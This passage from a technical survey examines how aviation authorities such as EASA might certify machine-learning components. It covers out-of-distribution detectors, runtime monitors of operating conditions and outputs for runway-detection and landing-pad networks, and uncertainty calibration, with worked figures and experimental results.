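Christensen and colleagues state that their safety nets guarantee correct outputs across the grid "as required by EASA guidelines", and match the method to eleven objectives in EASA's concept paper. They address LM-04, on generalisation bounds, by replacing a statistical limit with a gap of exactly zero. For LM-10 and IMP-11, which call for verification against requirements, they treat the table as the requirements and the full comparison as the verification. They cite the range checks for the out-of-distribution cases in LM-13.

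The argument for LM-04 is strong for grid points, since an exact count is better evidence than an estimate. But "required" overstates EASA's position, because LM-04 specifies quantifiable bounds, not zero error, and the concept paper is not binding. EASA would also have to accept the use of the same data for training and testing, which is reasonable only because the data contain every permitted input. Developers should repeat the comparison on the aircraft's processor, because rounding there could change a close decision. At the speeds measured on a workstation, this would take less than a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS.

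Damour and colleagues present an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence, with about 120 elements. It starts from the premise that authorities already recognise the standardised tables, so a system that matches the tables meets a specification they have already accepted. Damour and colleagues acknowledge that matching the tables might not be enough, because people cannot inspect how a network reaches its answers, so they added simulations that compare the hybrid with the tables over whole encounters.

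Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), using the draft standard from the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee. Some of them sit on that committee, but they describe the paper in a disclaimer as "a free interpretation of the current draft work" that reflects only their own view. None of these papers reports that an authority approved a safety net or agreed to one as a means of compliance for a particular aircraft. The technique is therefore at step 3 of acceptance at most, although its evidence is unusually complete for the few functions that have a table.

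## Out-of-distribution detectors

Developers of camera networks have no complete table of right answers, so they cannot check every image in advance. They can instead try to recognise an unfamiliar image when it arrives and discard the network's answer. An OOD detector does this with a score s(x), which should be higher the less an input x resembles the training data, and a threshold τ:

reject x if s(x) > τ.

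A false alarm is a normal input that the detector rejects, and a miss is an unfamiliar input that it accepts. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. Developers can measure the false alarm rate on normal images held out of training, but they can measure the miss rate only on the unfamiliar images they thought to collect.

### Four ways to score an image

Consider a network that sorts objects in the sky into aeroplanes, helicopters and background. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

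pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The network chooses the class with the largest p. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses this maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by a low value of p, the network's largest softmax probability, often fails because the network can strongly favour one class even on such inputs. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function, so its logits usually grow with distance and p approaches 1. Even on familiar images, p can be misleading. A network is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with p = 0.7 are right, and Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Developers can correct the calibration on a set of labelled images, but the correction is only reliable for similar images.

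The energy score, from Liu and colleagues in 2020, uses the size of the logits:

s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

Softmax loses this information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves p unchanged. The logits (8, 4, 4) and (2, −2, −2) both give a maximum p of 0.96, but their energies are −8.04 and −2.04. The energy score relies on the assumption that an unfamiliar input has few of the features the network learned in training, so all its logits are low. A traffic cone shaped like a helicopter's rotor mast could break this assumption by producing a high helicopter logit.

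Lee and colleagues proposed a score in 2018 that looks further inside the network. Let h(x) be the list of values in a late layer, called features. The developers calculate the average features μₖ of each class k and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ).

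This method measures distance relative to normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 10, and the two are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. The method assumes that the features of each class form an ellipsoidal cloud and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside every cloud. But training favors only features that help with the network's task. If nothing in training required the network to distinguish a runway from a long bright strip of solar panels, the two may fall in the same cloud.

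An autoencoder is a separate network that learns to copy images through a bottleneck. Its encoder E compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder D tries to restore the image from that list. The score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

Detection by reconstruction error assumes that the autoencoder can only restore the kinds of image it was trained on. But a uniform grey image of fog may be easy to restore even if no training image showed fog. The total error may also hardly change when the decoder removes a small object entirely, since a cone that covers 20 by 20 pixels occupies only 0.15% of a 512 by 512 image.

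### False alarms at ten frames a second

Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector keeps 95% of normal images. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector judges each frame alone, it raises

0.05 × 36,000 = 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar frames. Suppose that the scores of normal frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of frames from an unfamiliar scene follow the same curve around a mean of 2. A threshold of 1.645 rejects 5% of the normal frames and misses 36% of the unfamiliar ones. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require raising the threshold to about 5.0, and the detector would then miss 99.9% of the unfamiliar frames.

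Averaging the scores of several frames works better, because random variation partly cancels out. If each pair of frames has correlation ρ, the variance of an average over n frames is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

This variance falls in proportion to 1/n if the frames are independent (ρ = 0), but if they are correlated it never falls below ρσ², however many frames the detector averages. The table compares single frames with one-second averages, both at a threshold of 1.645.

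| Judged on | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 1,800 | 36% |
| Ten independent frames | 0.0004 | 13% |
| Ten frames, ρ = 0.5 | 48 | 32% |
| Ten frames, ρ = 0.9 | 152 | 35% |

If frames were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 2,800 hours. But successive frames of an approach show nearly the same scene, so the last row is probably more realistic. Most of that row's improvement comes from making one decision a second instead of ten.

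Averaging can also make a detector more likely to miss an unfamiliar input. If a solar farm's scores have a mean of 1, below the threshold, a single frame has a 26% chance of raising an alarm, but an average of ten independent frames has only a 2% chance. Averaging reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a score that is consistently too low. Cima and colleagues describe a similar problem with the network's own errors. An isolated error may disappear when a single pixel changes, but errors in a region with little training data tend to persist from frame to frame.

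*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a more formal way to combine evidence. The detector derives N examples from each input and gives each one a p-value, which is small if the example looks strange compared with normal data. It then calculates

M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

At ε = 0.5, ten p-values of 0.05 give a product of 3,125, while ten p-values of 0.5 give 1/32. If the examples are exchangeable with the normal data, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and M has an average of 1. M therefore exceeds 100 in at most 1% of normal cases. A second step, CUSUM, accumulates high values of M over time, so a persistent rise triggers the alarm but a brief one may not. The 1% limit applies to a single input and not to the accumulated sum, because successive frames are correlated. It also doesn't limit how often the detector misses out-of-distribution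 inputs.

### Benchmarks with near and far inputs

OpenOOD is a widely used toolkit for comparing detectors. Version 1.5, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), separates near-OOD images, whose categories resemble those in training, from far-OOD images such as textures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random normal one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

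For a network trained on 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of about 76% on near images and 85% on far ones. The newer ReAct method, which clips unusually high values in a late layer and can then apply the energy score, did much better on far images, at about 94%, but barely better on near ones, at about 77%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with ReAct's AUROCs would miss about 73% of near images and 29% of far ones at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

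In aviation, for a network trained on clear days, a snowy night is probably a far case and the solar farm a near one. An average over a benchmark's images doesn't predict how well a detector will handle either, because the average depends on which images were chosen and in what proportions. AUROC also summarises performance across all possible thresholds, whereas a product needs one. Some comparisons set the threshold using knowledge of the unfamiliar test images, which developers won't have in practice. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) is about how to choose a threshold.

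### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether better algorithms could solve the problem. In their setting, a learner trains only on normal examples, then has to classify normal inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best result its family of functions allows, for any unfamiliar inputs within a stated class of possibilities.

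They proved that this is impossible in several situations, including common cases where normal and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, suppose some training images show a runway in light haze. In operation, every hazy image might also show a runway, in which case the detector should accept it. But most images that look like this might instead show smoke over a field, in which case the detector should reject them. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm produces the same detector, which is wrong in one of them. More training data would not help.

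Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One such set of conditions is that normal and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of networks is rich enough. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, though there are too many to enumerate. The theorem describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, so an applicant cannot use it to calculate how much training data is needed. The applicant would also have to assume that normal and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the training data cannot confirm it.

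These results rule out a universal detector in the situations they cover, but they don't rule out a useful one. An applicant therefore has to say which unfamiliar inputs the detector is supposed to catch and why others are unlikely.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector for unfamiliar inputs may be aimed at the wrong target. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that what matters for safety is whether the network's answer is right. They define the scope of a network f as the inputs it gets right,

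scope of f = { x : f(x) is the right answer },

and call everything else out of model scope. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Because the scope belongs to one particular network, retraining changes it, even if the data stay the same.

Their experiment measured the best that OOD detection could do, by using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector and counting how many of the network's errors it caught. They paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial changes. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. Even for new classes, where every answer is necessarily wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered and adversarial images, and also rejected many images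 that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. One of the networks was right on 93.7% of ordinary images, so it makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. But if only one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, as might happen in operation, it catches under 2% of the errors. The objection is therefore stronger in practice than the reported figure suggests.

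Guérin and colleagues refute the claim that a system is safe because its OOD detector is good. However, a detector can miss most of a network's errors and still be valuable. Developers need it to identify inputs to which the error rate estimated from test data does not apply. They do not need it to find every error on familiar inputs, because the estimate already accounts for those errors.

They also question whether OOD is defined clearly enough to test against. When they brightened ordinary images in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step the network still classified most images correctly, so it is unclear whether to call those images OOD. They suggest calling a set of images OOD if accuracy on it falls below a stated level, but this definition doesn't apply to individual images. Where images have labels, checking whether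 the network's answers are correct doesn't require choosing such a level.

Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that the rankings depended on whether the task was recognising unfamiliar images or catching the network's errors. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors, but not at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers then left out the training images that the network got wrong, so that the detector would not treat those mistakes as safe. This raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%.

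### A runway detector under fog and noise

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on a network that finds runways during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. Their OOD detector measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.

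They then repeated the test with five kinds of corruption at three levels each. The table gives some of the results as shares of the test images.

| Images | Network wrong | Wrong and accepted by the detector | Right and rejected by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
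| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% |

The detector rejected 19.1% of the unaltered images, which caught errors on 4.1% of all unaltered images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 3.9%, so the detector was hardly better than chance at finding errors in these images. A box detector that examines the network's late features rejected only 10.6% but caught errors on 4.0%, about twice what rejecting that many at random would catch.

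On most corrupted images, however, the detector based on four simple measurements caught far more errors than the boxes did, partly because it rejected almost every image. With light noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, including correctly handled ones that made up two thirds of the total. It failed on medium frosted blur, probably because this scrambles local detail without changing the four averages much. Dario and colleagues conclude that the detectors complement each other, but that together they reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

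The network's error rate is high partly because the test was strict about the runway's position and the unaltered set includes images from outside the permitted approach path. The results are therefore better evidence about the detectors than about how a finished landing aid would perform. Still, unlike most OOD benchmarks, the test uses a task close to what an applicant might propose.

Dario and colleagues also propose reserving "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and its distribution. They would classify scores based on softmax, energy or internal features as model-scope monitors, because an alarm from them could mean an unusual image or an error by the network. The distinction matters to an applicant who wants to claim that a detector is independent of the network.

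*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in another sense. It proposes identifying the internal features that a landing network's position estimate relies on, and discarding the estimate when those features are absent. This could catch an ordinary-looking image for which the network produces a confident estimate without activating any runway features. It would probably accept the solar farm if the panels activate the same features as a runway.

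### The distribution discriminator

EASA and Daedalean considered the problem in two joint projects. They use the term "distribution discriminator" for a component that checks whether data follow the expected distribution. In the second project's report, Cima and colleagues compare it with a list of named parameters such as altitude and brightness. A discriminator is more powerful and depends less on what people thought to list, but people can't easily understand how it works.

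Cima and colleagues say that no method can determine with certainty whether an input is out of distribution. All are statistical tests, which give evidence for or against a hypothesis and have some probability of error in each direction. Images make the tests harder because a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 dimensions, and realistic images fill only a tiny, irregular part of that space.

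In so many dimensions, the point of highest probability density can be far from nearly all the data. Suppose each of the 786,432 values varied independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every image would then lie between 884 and 890 units from the average image. The average image itself would have the highest density, so a detector that rejected only low-density images would accept it, although it looks nothing like a normal image.

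The usual remedy is a projection π, which reduces each image to a short list of numbers before any test:

image space → π → smaller space.

Principal component analysis does this by fitting an ellipsoid to the data and keeping its longest axes. It is simple, but it applies the same linear rule to the whole space. An autoencoder's encoder can follow curved patterns but is less transparent. Cima and colleagues point out that it may be hard to tell which part of the smaller space real images occupy and how they are distributed there. Engineers can at least restore test images from their short lists of numbers to measure how much information the projection loses.

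As with ODD coverage, a good result after projection proves nothing about what the projection discarded, so Cima and colleagues want the projection's quality to be measurable. They also suggest calculating image properties separately for parts of an image, since an aircraft may be invisible against one dark patch even if the whole image has normal contrast. They further suggest running several networks and treating disagreement as a warning, which works only to the extent that the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

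### What a certification argument would need

Suppose a share q of inputs is unfamiliar and the detector misses a share m of those. Then a share

q × m

of all inputs is unfamiliar and still gets through. If q is 0.001, an applicant who wants to keep this share to 0.00001 needs a miss rate of at most 1%. By the 3/n rule, 300 unfamiliar inputs without a miss would support that with 95% confidence.

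Three hundred is a small number, but the inputs would have to be a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs the fleet will meet. At q = 0.001, the applicant would need about 300,000 independent inputs from operation to find that many, and some way to recognise them without relying on the detector. Cima and colleagues ask for "a careful analysis" of the probability that OOD data go undetected. They do not explain how to estimate this probability for inputs that nobody has collected, and this is the weakest point in the argument.

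An applicant might take additional credit for the network not failing on every unfamiliar input. If the network is wrong on 10% of them and the detector misses 10%, multiplying gives 1% that are both wrong and accepted, but this is valid only if the two errors are independent. If the detector misses exactly the inputs that the network gets wrong, the figure is 10%. Such overlap is plausible for a detector based on the network's own features, since the network may misclassify a cone because its features resemble a helicopter's, and the detector may accept it for the same reason. For redundant components in general, EASA asks applicants to check that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Here too, applicants can check this only on inputs they have.

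It is easier to argue that a separate detector is independent of the network if it examines the raw image, but in the runway experiment such a detector predicted errors on ordinary images poorly. Applicants therefore have to choose between a detector that helps predict the network's errors and one that is less likely to share them.

The detector also needs its own assurance. Cima and colleagues propose that the network, the software that tracks its results over time, and the OOD detector together receive a high assurance level. They contrast this with an automated taxiing system whose designers used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images but did not treat it as a trusted component. Some designers would like to give a complex network a low assurance level and rely on a monitor for safety, but Cima and colleagues object that recognising a dangerous situation may be as hard as the original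 task. If the monitor becomes that complex, they argue, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by improving the network directly.

EASA excludes learned components from levels A and B, and this would also apply to a learned detector. Its concept paper does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items within such a component. An applicant therefore could not use an autoencoder as a level A guard for a less rigorously developed network. The four measurements in the runway experiment are ordinary calculations with stored limits, so conventional software standards suit them much better than they suit a learned detector.

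EASA says that detectors "could be envisaged", which places them at step 3 of acceptance. It sets no maximum miss rate and names no preferred score. In objective EXP-05 of the concept paper, EASA goes somewhat further and asks for a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. Checking the distribution requires a stream of inputs, as in the earlier example of dusk approaches.

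Under objective EXP-08, the data that the system records include the results of this monitoring. Engineers could use these records to count and reduce false alarms in service. Misses are harder to find because they raise no alarm. If one accepted image in 100,000 is unfamiliar, somebody would have to review about 100,000 accepted images to find each miss.

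## Runtime monitors of conditions and outputs

Runtime monitors check a system during operation for signs of trouble other than the unusual inputs that an OOD detector scores. For example, a monitor may raise an alarm if a landing aid is used at an unapproved altitude or outputs runway corners that no real runway could have.

### Conditions, inputs and the network itself

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor compares named conditions, such as altitude, with stated limits, usually using sensors that the network does not use. An OOD monitor examines only the input. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values or its output for signs of a wrong answer. This last group includes limits on the network's confidence or estimated uncertainty, as well as consistency checks, such as whether a detected object has a plausible size or disappears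 from one frame to the next.

Their runway experiment ran one monitor of each kind in series. The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to accept only images taken 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8° and at most 4° to the side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The OOD monitor came next, with its four image measurements, followed by the network and then the box detector, which checks the network's late features. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares.

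| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 4.6% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 10.6% | 4.0% | 18.1% |
| ODD and boxes | 27.7% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the error rate among accepted images hardly fell. The ODD monitor caught only slightly more errors than random rejection would have, since rejecting 20.5% of the images at random would catch about 4.1%. The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the approved limits, so this is not a defect.

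The written ODD also required clear daylight and good weather. The data set contains no weather information, so the monitor could not check this. When the researchers added artificial fog, the position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the fog.

### People on the landing pad

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes in-flight tests of condition monitoring at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The monitored network uses a downward-facing camera to detect people on an air taxi's landing pad. The aircraft could land on a person the network misses, and a false detection forces it to wait or land elsewhere.

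| | OD (whole aircraft) | ODD (network) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The team set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) from the available training data and engineering judgement. At higher altitudes, a person covers too few pixels. High speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how a person looks from above. The zones keep trees, streets and houses out of the image.

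Each condition has its own sub-monitor. Satellite navigation gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the altitude monitor subtracts the terrain's elevation, which it reads from a stored map. A separate OOD monitor uses the same four image measurements as the runway experiment. A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if both the ODD monitor and the OOD monitor accept the situation.

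The team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. They planned six of the flights outside the ODD, for example at 10 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45°. They picked 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and labelled them by hand. Precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 74% and recall (the share of mannequins detected) was 51% across all 587 images. For images within the ODD, precision was 96% and recall was 87%.

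This is good evidence that the limits matter for this network. The improvement depends on the flight plan, however, and would be smaller for an operator that rarely leaves the ODD. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, at one airfield in good weather, and monitors of altitude, speed and angle can't help with those misses.

On the twelfth flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The flight was planned at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with a vertical camera, all within the limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison images, so a threshold between those values would separate the two groups perfectly. The team had chosen these four measures after interviewing experts on machine perception. The test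 covered only one kind of blur at one strength.

These results come from recorded images, and the monitors did not control the drone. The monitors also ran on the same computer as the network, whereas a certified design would probably need separate hardware.

### From a limit to a line of code

The DLR team wrote its checks of altitude, speed and camera angle in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams carry values calculated from them, and a trigger sends a message when a stated condition is true. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a monitor that calculates the average altitude over the last minute, updates it every second, and alerts the operator if it exceeds 300.

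Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe how to produce such checks from an ODD. Engineers enter the limits in a graphical tool and export them to a text file, and a script turns each limit into a trigger. An engineer still has to match the names and units by hand. The ODD may state an altitude in metres above the ground, while the flight log records millimetres above sea level. In their example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres became

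`trigger alt < 200.0` and `trigger alt > 230.0`,

which implies ground about 180 metres above sea level. If the engineer got this offset wrong, the monitor would reliably enforce the wrong limits.

Sensors cannot measure every condition. Engineers can define light rain by droplet size and rainfall rate, if the aircraft can measure both, but "cloudiness" and "urban environment" are harder to define. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that if no sensor can determine a condition, nobody can establish that the flight is inside the ODD, and the network cannot be used safely. A sensor failure in flight causes the same problem.

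RTLola's main advantage for certification is that engineers can analyse a monitor before it flies. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes tools that check a specification for consistency, calculate the resources it needs and translate it into a hardware circuit. In the 2024 project with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, the monitor had to meet the same aeronautical standards as other safety-critical parts. The engineers tested monitors on recorded logs, in simulation, on the aircraft's own hardware and in flight, though not every monitor went through all four stages. They changed the interface at each stage but not the specification, so that earlier evidence remained valid.

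### Ranges inside the network

Nobody writes requirements for a network's internal values, so monitors of these values use limits derived from data. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes two basic designs. Developers run the training data through the trained network and record either the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a layer, or the patterns of which neurons are above and below a threshold. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a value falls outside its recorded range or a pattern appears that never occurred in the training data.

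A monitor that accepts only exact matches to recorded neuron activation patterns is too strict. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a monitor for stop signs flagged about 33% of images, although the traffic-sign network misclassified only about 3%. If the two figures refer to comparable images, at least nine in ten alarms were false. Developers can set the monitor to also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons, but it may then miss more errors.

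Ranges can be too lenient, because a single box around all the training values also contains the empty space between groups of values. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) clusters training examples with similar patterns and draws a box for each cluster. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds boxes for the network's wrong answers and returns "uncertain" when a value lies in both kinds of box. If this happens often, either the boxes are too coarse or the network doesn't separate the classes well. The best layer to monitor varies. For networks that detect objects with laser scanners, *TRIM* (2026) cites evidence that early layers are more informative than the final ones.

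*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* tries to give a landing network's internal values a meaning by breaking its features down into 512 components. It calls a component "contentful" if it is active about equally often in images from four sources, which all show runways but differ in rendering style. A monitor that checks only 34 components reached an AUROC of 96%, but it only had to tell crops with a runway from crops in which all four runway corners lie outside the picture. This is probably much easier than telling a runway from a solar farm. A component can also be wrongly called contentful if it responds to an irrelevant feature that all four sources share, such as clear skies.

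### A landing network that estimates its own error

A network can also output an estimate of its own error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that does this when locating the four corners of a runway, in work supported by Airbus. A second step calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners. An error of more than two pixels can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

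For each coordinate of each corner, the network outputs a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. No one can label an image with the correct σ, so the network learns it through the cost function. For a bell-shaped error around the true value y, the cost is, apart from a constant,

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ.

If the estimate is off by 2 pixels, the loss is 2.00 for σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 2.11 for σ = 8. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's error on similar images.

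Estimates like these are calibrated if, for any fraction ρ, the true coordinate lies below the predicted ρ-quantile in a fraction ρ of cases. About 95% of true values should then lie within 1.96σ of the estimate. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but of little use, so Valentin and colleagues also measure sharpness, which here means how small the σ values are.

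They trained on about 10,000 images and validated on 1,261. Three network designs had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The one they used for the monitoring tests had a typical σ of about one pixel and was slightly overconfident. An interval meant to contain 95% of true values would contain only about 90%, so they suggest raising each σ by about 20%.

The validation images were selected randomly from the same collection, so many of them probably show runways that also appear in the training images. Dario and colleagues used the same collection but kept all images of each runway in the same subset, because images of one runway are so similar that a random split leaks information. The calibration result is therefore good evidence for runways in the training data but weaker evidence for new ones.

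### Checking the corners against each other

Besides using σ, Valentin and colleagues adapt receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a satellite navigation method in which a receiver compares redundant signals to find a faulty one.

Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude involve only six unknowns. The software finds the position and attitude that best fit the eight coordinates, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures the remaining differences rᵢ. It combines them into one number,

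T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²,

and rejects the image if T is too large. If the errors are independent and follow the predicted bell curves, T has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If every σ is too small by a factor of 1.2, the rate rises to about one in 120.

In one image, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits two correct corners and two that are so far off, so T was large. The researchers then imposed the same error on all the validation images, and the resulting T values were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the check can detect a large error in some of the corners. The test gives no detection rate for smaller errors or for the mistakes that networks actually make on unfamiliar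 images.

The check also detects less as the corner errors become more correlated, and nothing if they are perfectly correlated, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. The fit uses six of the eight dimensions, so an error that looks like a change in the aircraft's position leaves no differences for the check to detect. For example, if a network marked all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would fit perfectly, and the system would calculate a position well to one side of the real one.

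Comparing the calculated position with satellite navigation would probably expose this mistake, because the distance between parallel runways is usually much larger than the error in a satellite position. But if the camera is meant to guide the aircraft when satellite signals are missing, the comparison can't be made when it is needed.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

The network learns both σ and the corners from the same training images, so training does not determine what σ it outputs on an unfamiliar image. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may be "highly confident yet severely incorrect" on such images.

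Most of the evidence comes from classification, where researchers measure the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that this gap grows as image corruption becomes more severe, and concludes that confidence is no longer a useful proxy for accuracy under severe shift.

Recalibrating a network on normal images doesn't fix its overconfidence on shifted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, the most common method, on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, the overconfidence gap was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Combining several networks helped somewhat, and using a Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved the overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shift, recalibrated networks can be worse calibrated than uncorrected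 ones.

*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) studies models that output numbers, as a runway-corner detector does, and finds that they also often remain overconfident under shift. Its method increases the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, but by too little on the harder tests, and the test inputs are small compared with a camera image. A learned σ can therefore carry some information about unfamiliar inputs, but an applicant can't assume it is calibrated on them.

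The consistency check partly compensates for this. If σ is too small and the corners do not fit together, T becomes very large and the alarm goes off. If σ is too large, T becomes less sensitive, but an upper limit on σ can reject the image. Neither the check nor the limit catches an image for which the network is confident and the wrong corners fit together.

In its concept paper, EASA asks for both kinds of check in general terms. Objective EXP-06 concerns monitoring whether outputs stay within specified performance limits, and EXP-07 concerns monitoring whether they stay within a specified level of confidence. These objectives place output monitors at step 3 of acceptance. Neither specifies how an applicant should show that a stated confidence is correct for an unfamiliar input.

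### An old pattern and the role of time

Engineers used monitors long before neural networks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a NASA talk, lists RAIM and automatic ground-collision avoidance as existing examples and describes defining the monitor's criteria as a challenge.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, also describe online monitoring as an established architectural pattern that engineers have to adapt to AI. They note that a network with 99% accuracy is wrong once in 100 answers. They argue that a single wrong answer does not cause an accident in a well-designed system, because the designers have removed all single points of failure. They add that persistent errors are more dangerous, because another part of the system may fail while they last.

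They therefore propose monitors on three timescales. One checks the present value against its limits, a second looks for patterns in the recent past, such as an oscillating output, and a third extrapolates the current trend to predict a violation. Their design principles require, among other things, that the monitor share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors and create no unacceptable risk of its own. The first of these is hard to meet if the monitor depends on the network's own σ or internal values.

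Their experiment covers only monitoring of the current input. A network at Renault inspects photographs of welds, and simple rules reject photographs that are too dark, too bright or blurred. The metrology laboratory LNE tested the rules on 11,000 images. Recall was between 90% and 100% and precision between 68% and 79%, so about a fifth to a third of the alarms were false. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the photograph was clearly degraded, whether or not the network misjudged the weld, so the figures don't measure how many wrong verdicts the rules prevent. A larger share of the alarms would be false in a factory where degraded photographs are rarer than in the test.

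### What existing standards could cover

A monitor that checks altitude or speed has written requirements, a few lines of code and a small number of inputs. Engineers can trace each trigger to a limit in the ODD and test it on both sides of that limit. They could develop the monitor under DO-178C if it is software, or under DO-254 if it is hardware. For the other monitors, these standards cover only part of what an authority would need to know.

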